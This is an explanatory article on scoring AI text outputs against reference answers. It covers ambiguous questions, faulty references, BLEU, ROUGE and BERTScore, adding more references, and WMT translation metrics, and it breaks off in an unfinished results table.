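# Evaluating AI outputs against a reference answer when there is no single best response

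## What scoring against a reference answer assumes

Researchers usually test an AI system by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. For language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt, a simple way to score is to store one good answer to each prompt, called a reference answer, and compare every output with it. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls this method, reference-based evaluation, the most common approach to automatic evaluation of generated text, and calls similarity to the reference a "proxy" for quality. How good a proxy it is depends largely on how many good answers a prompt has.

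### The procedure

A reference-based evaluation has four steps:

1. Collect N prompts, and store a reference answer r for each prompt q.
2. Run the system on every prompt and record its output c.
3. Apply a comparison function f(q, c, r), which returns a number, often 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.
4. Average the N numbers.

The comparison function may test for identical strings, count shared words, or use a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the judge's verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c) and assumes one reference per question "for simplicity", while noting that some benchmarks store several. When the task is to pick from fixed options, such as whether a comment is toxic, the stored answer is called a gold label. This is the one rating that counts as correct, and it usually comes from merging several people's ratings.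 Reference-free evaluation scores the output using the prompt, the source material or written criteria instead of a stored answer.

SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, illustrates the whole procedure. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short factual questions. One asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference is "Wout Weghorst". A judge compares the model's answer with the reference and marks it correct if it contains the reference and contradicts nothing in it. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. The share of correct answers among all questions is the plain average of step 4. Wei and colleagues combine it with the share correct among attempted questions by taking the harmonic mean, an average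 that sits nearer the lower of the two. Under this score, declining a question hurts a model less than answering it wrongly.

### What has to be true

The acceptable set for a prompt is all the responses that a competent evaluator would accept. An evaluator wants to know how often a system's outputs fall inside that set, but scoring against a reference answer measures how close the outputs come, on average, to one member of it.

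The score measures quality under either of two conditions. The first is that there is only one acceptable answer, up to rewording, and the comparison function recognises the rewordings. The second is that there are many acceptable answers, but closeness to the reference tracks quality, so that a good answer quite unlike the reference still scores above a bad answer that resembles it. The second condition is hard to meet, because a bad summary can copy most of the reference and get one number wrong, while a good one can share hardly a phrase with it.

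An evaluator who only wants to rank systems can make a weaker assumption, that the comparison function misses the same share of good answers from every system. All the scores would then be too low, but their order would stay the same. This assumption needs checking for each benchmark.

### Where the assumption is harmless

The question "What is 17 times 24?" has one acceptable answer, 408, so a single stored reference is enough, and a short program can extract the number from the output. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka puts multiple-choice questions and exact numerical answers in this class, along with code that an evaluator can run.

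Scoring numerical answers also depends on conventions about rounding and units. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) notes that 1 + 3.14 is wrong for 1 + π in an exact computation but may be fine in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. In another of its cases, the question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is "6.79Nm" and the model answers "6.79". Accepting that answer is sensible because the question already supplies the unit.

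Benchmark writers can also make the assumption true by choosing questions that have only one correct answer. Wei and colleagues required each question to have a "single, indisputable answer". "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" does not qualify because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. The question writer had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. They kept only the questions on which the two people agreed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly requires questions to have one distinct correct answer, make the expected level of detail clear, and ask about facts that do not change.

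Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. The most common causes were ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradict each other, and questions with more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question asking for the year has two right answers.

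In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later reviewed a harder subset of 1,218 questions and dropped 101 non-numeric ones, about 8%, because they were ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers. The higher rate is probably partly due to selection, because questions that every strong model gets "wrong" will include the ones with a bad reference. The researchers also replaced exact numeric references with ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is now correct. On the same 1,073 questions, that change alone raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

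This care narrows SimpleQA's coverage. Wei and colleagues leave open whether skill at short factual answers carries over to long ones, and many prompts in other benchmarks are very different from SimpleQA's. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, allowing several labels per query. The model labelled 76% of the queries open-ended and 27% closed-ended.

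### Four ways it fails

The mildest failure is marking a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently. In Raschka's example, "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings but the same answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 36 models and 15 tasks, all with answers that are plainly right or wrong. It compared rigid text matching with labels from a language model, which had agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, rigid matching lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by about 24 points and dropped it some 18 places in the ranking, while Gemma-3 4B rose by 6 places. Rigid matching therefore penalizes some models more than others, which changes their ranking as well as their scores. The fix here is a better comparison function, because these questions do have only one acceptable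 answer.

A better comparison function does not help when several different answers are all good. Two editors can summarise the same report in three bullets and pick different findings. A story can have many good endings, and "How should I organize my desk?" has many workable answers. Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended queries, shows that users ask many such questions. If a judge checks whether a new desk plan is equivalent to the stored one, it can correctly report that the two differ, but the evaluator still does not know whether the new plan is good.

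Sometimes a question has no single best answer because it is unclear or incomplete. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, since the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "Is this film long?", asked about a 130-minute film, is vague, since the meaning is clear but the cutoff for "long" is not. Often the question leaves out a fact about the person asking. "Is coffee good for you?", an example from Malaviya and colleagues, calls for a different answer if the user has high blood pressure.

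Malaviya and colleagues tested how much such missing facts matter by adding invented details about the user to underspecified queries. They compared pairs of responses instead of scoring against a reference answer, but in both cases the evaluator has to guess which responses are acceptable. Without the details, human evaluators preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the evaluators saw the details, evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Much of that change may come from the models writing new responses. When the responses stayed the same and only the evaluators saw the details, human preferences barely changed, although those of language-model judges reversed.

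Disagreement about values is the hardest kind to fix. Two people asked to name the greatest philosopher of the 20th century can interpret the question the same way, know the same facts and still give different names, so more precise wording will not resolve their disagreement. If the reference answer is a single name, the score measures how often a system agrees with the person who wrote the reference.

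### When the reference is simply wrong

In each of those cases, the reference can be a good answer but not the only good one. A false reference is a separate problem with a simpler fix, which is to correct it.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, contained many faulty items. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passed 668 items as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty item concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The reference answer was "less than 1", based on tiny numerical differences between hardware routines, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

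Across eight models, average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected benchmark, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with a faulty question or answer. The checking relied partly on models' own repeated attempts at the questions, so some of the gain may come from a bias towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and a gain of that size is hard to explain by that bias alone.

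References also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found a 2023 benchmark that still listed China as the most populous country after India had overtaken it. In five popular benchmarks, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated references by July 2025. These figures are estimates, because the automatic search for current answers was right in about nine of ten checked cases. When a program writes the references, one bug can also make many of them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports a tax benchmark whose answer program left out a rule that an amount cannot fall below zero. Adding the rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

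In practice the two kinds of fault occur together. Zhao and colleagues built an automatic checker and examined 80 cases where it still disagreed with the benchmark's label. The checker was wrong in 27 of them, and the other 53 were problems of annotation or ambiguity, including both doubtful references and questions with several valid answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise distinguishes between errors inherited from older datasets and items "with no stable single best answer". It argues that items of the second kind may be usable for training, where noise averages out, but are poor for ranking models.

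### AmbigQA: one question, several readings

Ambiguity is common even in short factual questions. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) took its questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google searches that earlier researchers had scored as though each had one answer. One user had asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. The ambiguity becomes clear only on reading the Wikipedia article, which gives both the London premiere on 4 November 2001 and the cinema release on 16 November.

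Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. For each answer, they also edited the question slightly so that only that answer fit, for example by asking when a film came out "in cinemas". More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. Some didn't specify which event or person the user meant. For example, Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III have different career totals. Others left unclear what to count, such as whether a bonus episode belongs to a television season.

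In AmbigQA, the reference is a list of n distinct answers, each stored as a set of strings so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" count as one answer. If a system returns m answers and k of them are correct, its precision is k/m, its recall is k/n, and its score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. A system that gives only 16 November for the Harry Potter question has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.67. Against a single stored reference of 4 November, it would have scored zero. A full score on AmbigQA requires a correct answer for every reading of the question, not just one acceptable answer.

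People also find it hard to write down the full list. Two workers given the same question agreed at an F1 of only 60.8, though after a further round of checking, the authors and the workers agreed at 89.0 on a sample of 50.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, object that some of the listed answers do not conflict. They define a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" was labeled ambiguous because its answers named a peak, a state and a country, but all three describe the same spot. They found that 206 AmbigQA questions flagged as ambiguous by earlier methods have only one reading by this test. The fix for the pine tree question is a comparison function that accepts several levels of detail, whereas the Harry Potter question needs a second reference or clearer wording.

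Ambiguity in a benchmark also limits how high a system can score. In *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018) calculated that a system's expected score on one widely used question set could not exceed 83.4%, because the wording often fitted several answers equally well. Their own system scored 78.1%, only 5.3 points below that limit.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and rater error

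Gold labels raise the same problem but are easier to analyse, because the options are few and fixed. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rating whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may answer no, taking the word as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War.

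In the framework, raters read the instructions, interpret them and give a rating, and the evaluator merges the ratings into one label. Such a split can arise because the instructions are ambiguous and allow several interpretations, or because they are vague about where to draw the line between ratings. Either problem can produce an indeterminate item, which has more than one correct response. Rater error, such as a slip or a misreading, is a third source of disagreement and the only one that requires someone to be wrong. The evaluator cannot tell from a three-to-two vote count alone which of the three caused the split.

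Guerdan and colleagues define the valid response set V, the acceptable set for a question with fixed options, as every option that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. The usual score is the probability that the model's response equals the gold label, P(Y = gold). They define true performance as the probability that the response is in V, P(Y ∈ V). If the gold label is in V, every response that matches it is also in V, so the usual score can equal true performance or understate it, but not exceed it. In their experiment on synthetic data, the shortfall grew with the share of indeterminate items. Rater error can make the usual score too high, because when the gold label is outside V, a model gets credit for repeating the raters' mistake.

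Finding V for every item takes a lot of work, so they propose bounds that need less information. Suppose a model matches 70% of the gold labels, all of them valid, and 20% of the items are indeterminate. If every miss falls on an item with one right answer, true performance is 70%. If the misses include all the indeterminate items and the model's responses to them are all acceptable, it is 90%. An evaluator who also knows which items are indeterminate can lower the upper bound. If misses on those items make up 8% of the test, it drops to 78%.

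It is hard to identify which items are indeterminate. As a shortcut, Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting items by how far raters agree and treating those below some threshold as indeterminate. But careless raters also lower agreement, so this method can mistake rater error for indeterminacy. An evaluator could instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every option the rater finds reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues argue that deleting the indeterminate items is not much of a solution either, since many people regard judgements about harm and safety as inherently subjective.

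Somebody also has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and in disputes over values, people may disagree about exactly that. The framework is limited to forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one option. An evaluator can write V out in full for the Cheesehead sentence, as {yes, no}, but can't list every good summary of a report.

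## Measuring similarity to one reference, or to several

An evaluator who can't list every good answer can store one or a few and measure how similar each output is to them. The measures differ in how much rewording they allow. Exact match allows none, BLEU and ROUGE count shared words, BERTScore compares words by meaning, and small trained models classify two answers as equivalent or not. All of these measures need a stored answer that means roughly the same as the output, so evaluators have also tried adding more references.

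### Exact match, BLEU and ROUGE

Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. In practice, a program first has to find the answer inside a longer output, for instance by looking for the words "Final answer:", and this step can fail. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, rigid matching lowered the measured accuracy of Llama-3 70B on maths problems by about 30 points. About 29 of those points came from outputs in which the program could not find an answer.

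For translation, exact match is close to useless, because two professionals rarely produce the same sentence. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, wrote that translation has "no single gold standard". Papineni's group at IBM designed BLEU to give partial credit for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each n from 1 to 4, count the n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs there, so a system can't score well by repeating "the".
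2. Add up these counts over the whole test set and divide by the number of n-grams in the outputs. The result is the precision pₙ.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty BP, which lowers the score when the outputs are shorter than the references.

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the total length of the outputs and r the total length of the references. Outputs half as long as the references get a penalty factor of e^(−1), or about 0.37.

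ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, mostly measures recall. ROUGE-n is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday". The table compares a false output with a correct one.

| Output | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU, n up to 2 | BLEU, n up to 4 | ROUGE-L recall |
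|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting was postponed until Monday" (false) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| "They put the meeting off to Friday" (correct) | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 |

The false sentence also matches 3 of 4 three-word runs and 2 of 3 four-word runs. Its four precisions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of that, their geometric mean, is 0.76. The correct sentence shares no three-word run with the reference, so one of its precisions is zero, which makes its geometric mean zero. Software that scores single sentences often adds a small constant to avoid this, but the false sentence still scores higher. These measures weight every word equally, although the day is the only word in the false sentence that would make someone miss the meeting.

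### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore uses a language model, originally one called BERT, to turn each word into a vector. This is a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the two words are. Each word xᵢ of the reference is paired with its closest word yⱼ in the output, and recall is the average similarity of those pairs:

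R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision P is the same average taken over the words of the output, and the usual score is the F1 of precision and recall. An optional weighting makes rare words count more. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes helped a little on translation.

BERTScore was tested on data from a 2018 translation contest in which people had rated the outputs. For German to English, the rank correlation with human ratings of individual translations was 0.415 for BLEU and 0.550 for BERTScore. This means BLEU put about 71% of pairs of translations in the same order as the human ratings did, and BERTScore about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

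BERTScore still has trouble with small changes that reverse the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore and BLEU on sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A true paraphrase scored above a false one 53% of the time with BLEU, barely better than chance, and 69% of the time with BERTScore. The false sentence about the meeting would probably also get a high BERTScore, since five of its six words match the reference and "Monday" appears in much the same contexts as "Friday".

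### Why poor sentence scores could still rank systems

BLEU can score single sentences badly, but it did remarkably well in its first tests. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) had 20 people rate English translations of 50 Chinese sentences, produced by three programs and two humans. BLEU's scores for the five translators correlated at 0.99 with the ratings from judges who spoke only English, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. That is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only five points and the human translators were probably far better than the programs of 2002. But BLEU also did well in larger tests. In the German-to-English data that Zhang and colleagues used, its scores for 16 systems correlated at 0.97 with human scores, even though it got nearly three in ten of the individual pairs wrong.

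Averaging explains this, because lucky matches in some sentences offset unlucky mismatches in others. If each sentence's score is its true quality plus an independent error, the error in the average over n sentences shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 2,500 sentences, it is a fiftieth of the error on a single sentence.

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) compared BLEU with a human-based score that counts the edits a person needs to turn a translation into a correct one. With one reference per Chinese sentence, the correlation was 0.46 for single sentences, 0.78 for groups of eight and 0.98 for groups of 64. The last figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because they drew every group from the same 82 sentences. The large groups therefore overlapped heavily, and the comparison was in effect between five translation systems.

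Averaging does not cancel errors that all go in the same direction. If a system consistently words good translations differently from the people who wrote the references, it loses points on every sentence, however large the test set is. Dreyer and Marcu describe a bias of this kind in the evaluations of the preceding years. Automatic measures had favoured statistical translation systems, and disagreed with human evaluators when the comparison included rule-based systems or human translators. Some later translation metrics are trained on human ratings, which is one way to reduce such biases.

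### Dialogue, where the good answers differ in meaning

Translations of the same sentence share a meaning, but good replies in a conversation often don't. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both are fine, but the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

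By then, researchers had started using BLEU and ROUGE to evaluate chatbots, mostly without checking the scores against human opinion. To check them, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system, with five possible replies to each. One reply came from a person, one was a random line from elsewhere in the data, and three came from dialogue systems. Volunteers rated each reply from 1 to 5.

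On Twitter, BLEU with n up to 2 had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.36. ROUGE reached 0.12, and three measures based on older word vectors, which ignore context, reached between 0.21 and 0.23. On the Ubuntu conversations, no measure's correlation was distinguishable from zero. The raters were consistent, since the average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95. The replies also ranged from random to human-written, and such varied quality normally makes a high correlation easier to get.

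When one user wrote that they had never felt so sad, a system replied that it was "just so happy for you". The word-vector measures scored this reply highly, probably because the reference contained "welcome", whose vector tends to be close to that of "happy". BLEU was also sensitive to length. Its average score on Twitter, with n up to 2, was 0.07 when the reply was close to the reference in length and 0.04 when it was not, though people rated the two groups about equally.

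The study is now mainly of historical interest because its dialogue systems are very weak by current standards. It was also small, with only 100 replies per dataset, so each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. It compared scores reply by reply, so averages over thousands of replies might still have ranked the systems correctly. But this can't be assumed, because on the Ubuntu data the word-vector scores differed by statistically significant amounts between dialogue systems, even though they had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies.

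### Short answers, where the difficulty is rewording

When a question has one right answer, the comparison function only has to recognise rewordings of it. Researchers can train a model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, instead of measuring how similar the two are.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built such a model, BERT-as-a-Judge, from a small language model with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the reference and the output, and estimates the probability that the output is correct. They trained it on about a million examples that a larger model had labelled. The table shows how often each method agreed with that larger model's labels on the test questions.

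| Type of question | Rigid matching | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Answers taken from a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Maths | 87.3% | 93.9% |

The rigid method for answers taken from a passage was ROUGE-L, which did worst of the three. Google's Gemma-3 4B lost 31 points of measured accuracy on these questions, although it nearly always followed the required format. Its answers were often correct but wordier than the reference.

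The small model did about as well as general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size. This may be partly because the same larger model labeled both the training and the test data. The shared source of labels can't have skewed the result much, however, since people nearly always agreed with the labels. In a third of the few disagreements, a reasonable person could have marked the answer either way.

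When the researchers showed the model only the two answers, without the question, agreement on passage questions fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. Whether two answers are equivalent therefore sometimes depends on the question. The researchers also tried BLEURT, an older trained similarity metric, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.5. On several tasks, BLEURT's agreement with the labels was almost exactly equal to the share of wrong answers, so it must have marked nearly every answer wrong. A different cutoff might have helped, but there is no obvious way to choose one in advance.

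Training the model takes little data and compute. With a tenth of the examples and two hours on a graphics processor, it already did as well on multiple choice and maths as it did with all of them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested it mainly in English, and only on questions with verifiable answers. The model would not help with the invitation to the movies, because accepting and declining are not equivalent.

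### How much does another reference help?

The obvious remedy is to store several good answers, as BLEU's designers intended. With several references, BLEU counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often, and bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the output. Papineni and colleagues avoided ordinary recall because different translators choose different words for the same thing, and a good translation uses only one of those words. BERTScore compares the output with each reference and keeps the highest score.

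In the meeexample of the meeting, adding a second reference, "They moved the meeting to Friday", raises the correct output's matches from 3 to 5 of 7 words and from 1 to 2 of 6 word pairs. The false output still scores higher, with 5 of 6 words and 4 of 5 pairs.

A simple model shows how many references an evaluator would need. Suppose people who answer a prompt write acceptable answer i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator collects M references independently from such people. Now someone from the same group writes a new answer. With probability pᵢ it is answer i, and the chance that all M references missed that answer is (1 − pᵢ)^M. The expected coverage, meaning the probability that the new answer is among the references, is therefore

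coverage = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^M

With 100 equally likely answers, one reference covers 1% and ten cover about 9.6%. Reaching 90% takes about 230 references.

Real answers are rarely equally likely, so the first few references are more useful and the later ones less so. Suppose half the people give the same answer and the other half split evenly among 50 rarer ones. One reference covers about a quarter of new answers and ten cover 55%, but 100 cover only 82%.

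The comparison function determines which answers count as separate. Under exact match, every wording is a separate answer, so each pᵢ is tiny. A good equivalence model merges all rewordings into one answer, which raises the pᵢ and reduces the number of references needed. BLEU and BERTScore fall in between because they give partial credit to answers that are close to a reference. The formula also assumes that the system's answers come from the same distribution as the references. A language model may often produce answers that few people would write, in which case human references will cover less of its output than the formula predicts.

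Several references don't guarantee a useful score either. Zhang and colleagues compared metric scores for 12 image-captioning systems, using about five reference captions per image, with the share of each system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was about zero for BLEU, 0.89 for BERTScore's recall, and −0.11 for BERTScore's precision. Precision may have correlated poorly partly because it penalizes true details that no reference mentions.

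### Grammar correction and the advantage of doing little

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated the probabilities pᵢ for a real task. They asked online workers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words, written by learners of English. To estimate how many possible corrections the workers had not written, they used a statistical method developed for counting undiscovered gene variants.

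The average sentence had about 1,350 different corrections. One or two common ones accounted for 37% of what people wrote, and the 74 most common for 75%. The remaining quarter was spread over more than a thousand rare corrections. Other people judged even the rarest to be valid 78% of the time, so most were not mistakes by the workers.

A perfect system, one that always corrects a sentence the way some competent person would, therefore scores badly. Even with 20 references per sentence, only about 50% of its corrections are expected to match a reference exactly, and each further reference adds less than half a percentage point. The field's standard score compares individual edits instead of whole sentences, and with the usual two references the perfect system gets 0.42 out of 1.

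Earlier researchers had proposed dividing every score by a human corrector's score, which would work if low coverage lowered all scores by the same factor. But two existing systems scored higher than the simulated perfect one, and Choshen and Abend argue that these systems did so by changing very little.

Their argument is a short calculation. A system has found a phrase that is wrong with probability p_detect. It can produce a valid correction with probability p_correct, and the references include a given valid correction with probability p_coverage. Leaving the phrase alone pays off if the phrase was right after all. So the system does better to leave it whenever

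p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

Suppose a phrase is wrong with probability 0.8, the system can fix it with probability 0.6, and coverage is 0.3. Correcting the phrase earns credit with probability 0.18, while leaving it unchanged earns credit with probability 0.20, so a system tuned to the score will learn to ignore an error it can probably fix. With full coverage, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.20, and the system would make the correction.

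Real systems behaved as this predicts. One human annotator changed six words in each of 36 sentences, while no system changed that many in more than five sentences. Systems also fixed errors with few possible corrections, such as a wrong plural, more often than they replaced a badly chosen verb, but verbs may simply be harder to correct. For a more direct test, Choshen and Abend took a system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. With more references, the winning candidates changed more words. They found the same in text simplification, where one system's selected outputs left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. Both tests only chose among finished outputs, but developers who train directly on such a score create the same incentive.

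The usual way of validating a metric can miss this problem. If every system compared makes too few changes, a metric that rewards caution can still rank them in the same order as human judges.

### Writing down billions of translations

Dreyer and Marcu tried to solve the coverage problem by generating huge numbers of references. They reasoned that BLEU and similar measures calculate distances well but fail because they have too few references. So they built software in which an annotator lists alternatives for each phrase and then combines them. For the Spanish "primer ministro", the annotator might enter "prime minister", "PM" and "head of government", and reuse that list inside longer phrases. Ten positions with eight options each give 8^10 sentences, or about a billion.

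They did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences. After they merged all the annotators' work, the median sentence had tens of billions of English translations. Their score, HyTER, is the smallest number of word edits needed to turn an output into the closest of these translations, divided by that translation's length, so a perfect translation should score 0.

Even so, the networks missed many translations. Dreyer and Marcu compared translations that professionals had written independently with the nearest stored version, and the average distance was 19% of that version's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial differences, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or a different spelling of a name. A looser comparison function could ignore many of those. The rest would be harder to allow for automatically, because they involve words that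 are interchangeable only in a particular context.

The gains over ordinary multiple references were mixed. These are the correlations with the human editing score for single sentences:

| Measure | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 1 reference | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| BLEU, 4 references | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| HyTER | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Going from one reference to four helped BLEU a great deal in both languages. Going from four to billions helped for Chinese but not for Arabic, although the comparison is imperfect because the measure also changed, from BLEU to HyTER. For groups of 64 sentences, all three were between 0.96 and 0.98. HyTER separated human from machine translations more clearly than BLEU did. Under HyTER, the average error score of machine translations was 1.9 times that of human ones, compared with about 1.4 times under BLEU with three references. Human raters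 saw a roughly tenfold difference.

Each annotator needed at least two hours per sentence. Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators, for a total of 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence.

### Extra references from a model

A language model can produce extra references in seconds. Ito and colleagues use "pseudo-references" to mean references that come from another model or a simple rule. In one translation metric they describe, a second translation system writes the pseudo-reference, and the metric measures how far the tested system's output is from it. The method works only as well as the second system does, and an evaluator testing the strongest available model may not have a better one to write the references.

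Paraphrasing an existing human reference is safer, since the model only has to preserve a meaning that a person has already supplied. Many of HyTER's annotators worked from an English translation without seeing the original, so their networks were handwritten paraphrases and give some idea of what this approach can gain. The results suggest that paraphrases can help with scoring single sentences, as they did for Chinese, but add little when ranking systems on a large test set. Automatic paraphrases would cost far less, but they can also introduce errors. Even some of the handwritten ones were ungrammatical. Among the stored translations that came closest to real outputs, about one in ten was not rated grammatical by any of three judges.

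Paraphrases also keep the meaning of the original answer. If a model paraphrased the reply that declines the movie a hundred times, a reply that accepts would still match none of them. Having a model rewrite the reference to resemble each output has the same limitation if the rewrite must keep the reference's meaning. Somebody has to write a different answer to cover replies that accept. Liu and colleagues describe earlier dialogue research that added other plausible replies as references, in one case by retrieving 15 from elsewhere in the data. Even with several human-checked replies per conversation, standard BLEU did not correlate strongly with people's ratings.

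## Scoring translations with and without a human reference

A translation's source text determines what it should mean, so a metric can compare the output with the source instead of a reference answer. Translation researchers call this kind of reference-free evaluation quality estimation. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest in which metrics with and without a reference score the same translations. People also rate those translations, so the organisers can check which metrics match the human ratings.

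### What goes into each metric

BLEU applies a fixed formula to the output and the reference. Most newer metrics are neural networks that predict the rating a person would give. Their developers train them on translations that people rated in earlier contests. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe several designs, which differ mainly in their inputs:

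| Metric | Inputs besides the output | How it produces a score |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | Turns each text into a vector, then maps the three vectors to a number |
| COMETKiwi | Source | Encodes source and output together, then maps the result to a number |
| MetricX | Source, with or without a reference | Predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better |

Google's MetricX is a hybrid, meaning it works with or without a reference. Its developers built the 2025 version by training the language model Gemma 3 12B to output a number instead of text. They trained it first on overall quality ratings and then on a mix of those ratings and scores based on error counts.

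WMT uses two kinds of human rating, ESA and MQM. Under ESA, annotators mark errors and then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). Under MQM, the score comes from the marked errors alone, generally with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

### The style of the reference

Before these metrics became standard, *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) showed that the style of a reference affects which systems score well. Human translators often stay close to the wording of the source, which produces a stiff style called translationese. A reference in that style favors systems that translate literally.

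Freitag and colleagues had linguists paraphrase existing reference translations for English-to-German translation. Metrics that used the paraphrases agreed better with human ratings. This also held for systems trained to write more natural text, which metrics with ordinary references had often misjudged. Giving BLEU several references didn't improve its agreement with those ratings for high-quality output.

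### WMT25: the reference helped most on single segments

The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs, and professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of them. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic evaluators on the output of about 20 translation systems per pair. Twelve of the evaluators were general-purpose language models that judged translations without a reference. The organisers chose difficult source texts and split them into segments about a paragraph long.

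To test how well an evaluator ranks systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value, p_human, and the same test on the evaluator's scores gives p_metric. The evaluator's result is the average over all pairs of

1 − |p_human − p_metric|

If people clearly favour one of two systems (p = 0.02) and the evaluator favours the same one less clearly (p = 0.20), the pair counts as 0.82. For single segments, the measure compares translations of the same text two at a time and gives the share of pairs that the evaluator and the annotator rank the same way. If either rates two translations as tied, the other must too for the pair to count as a match.

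These are the averages over the 14 pairs with references:

| Evaluator | Reference? | Ranking systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
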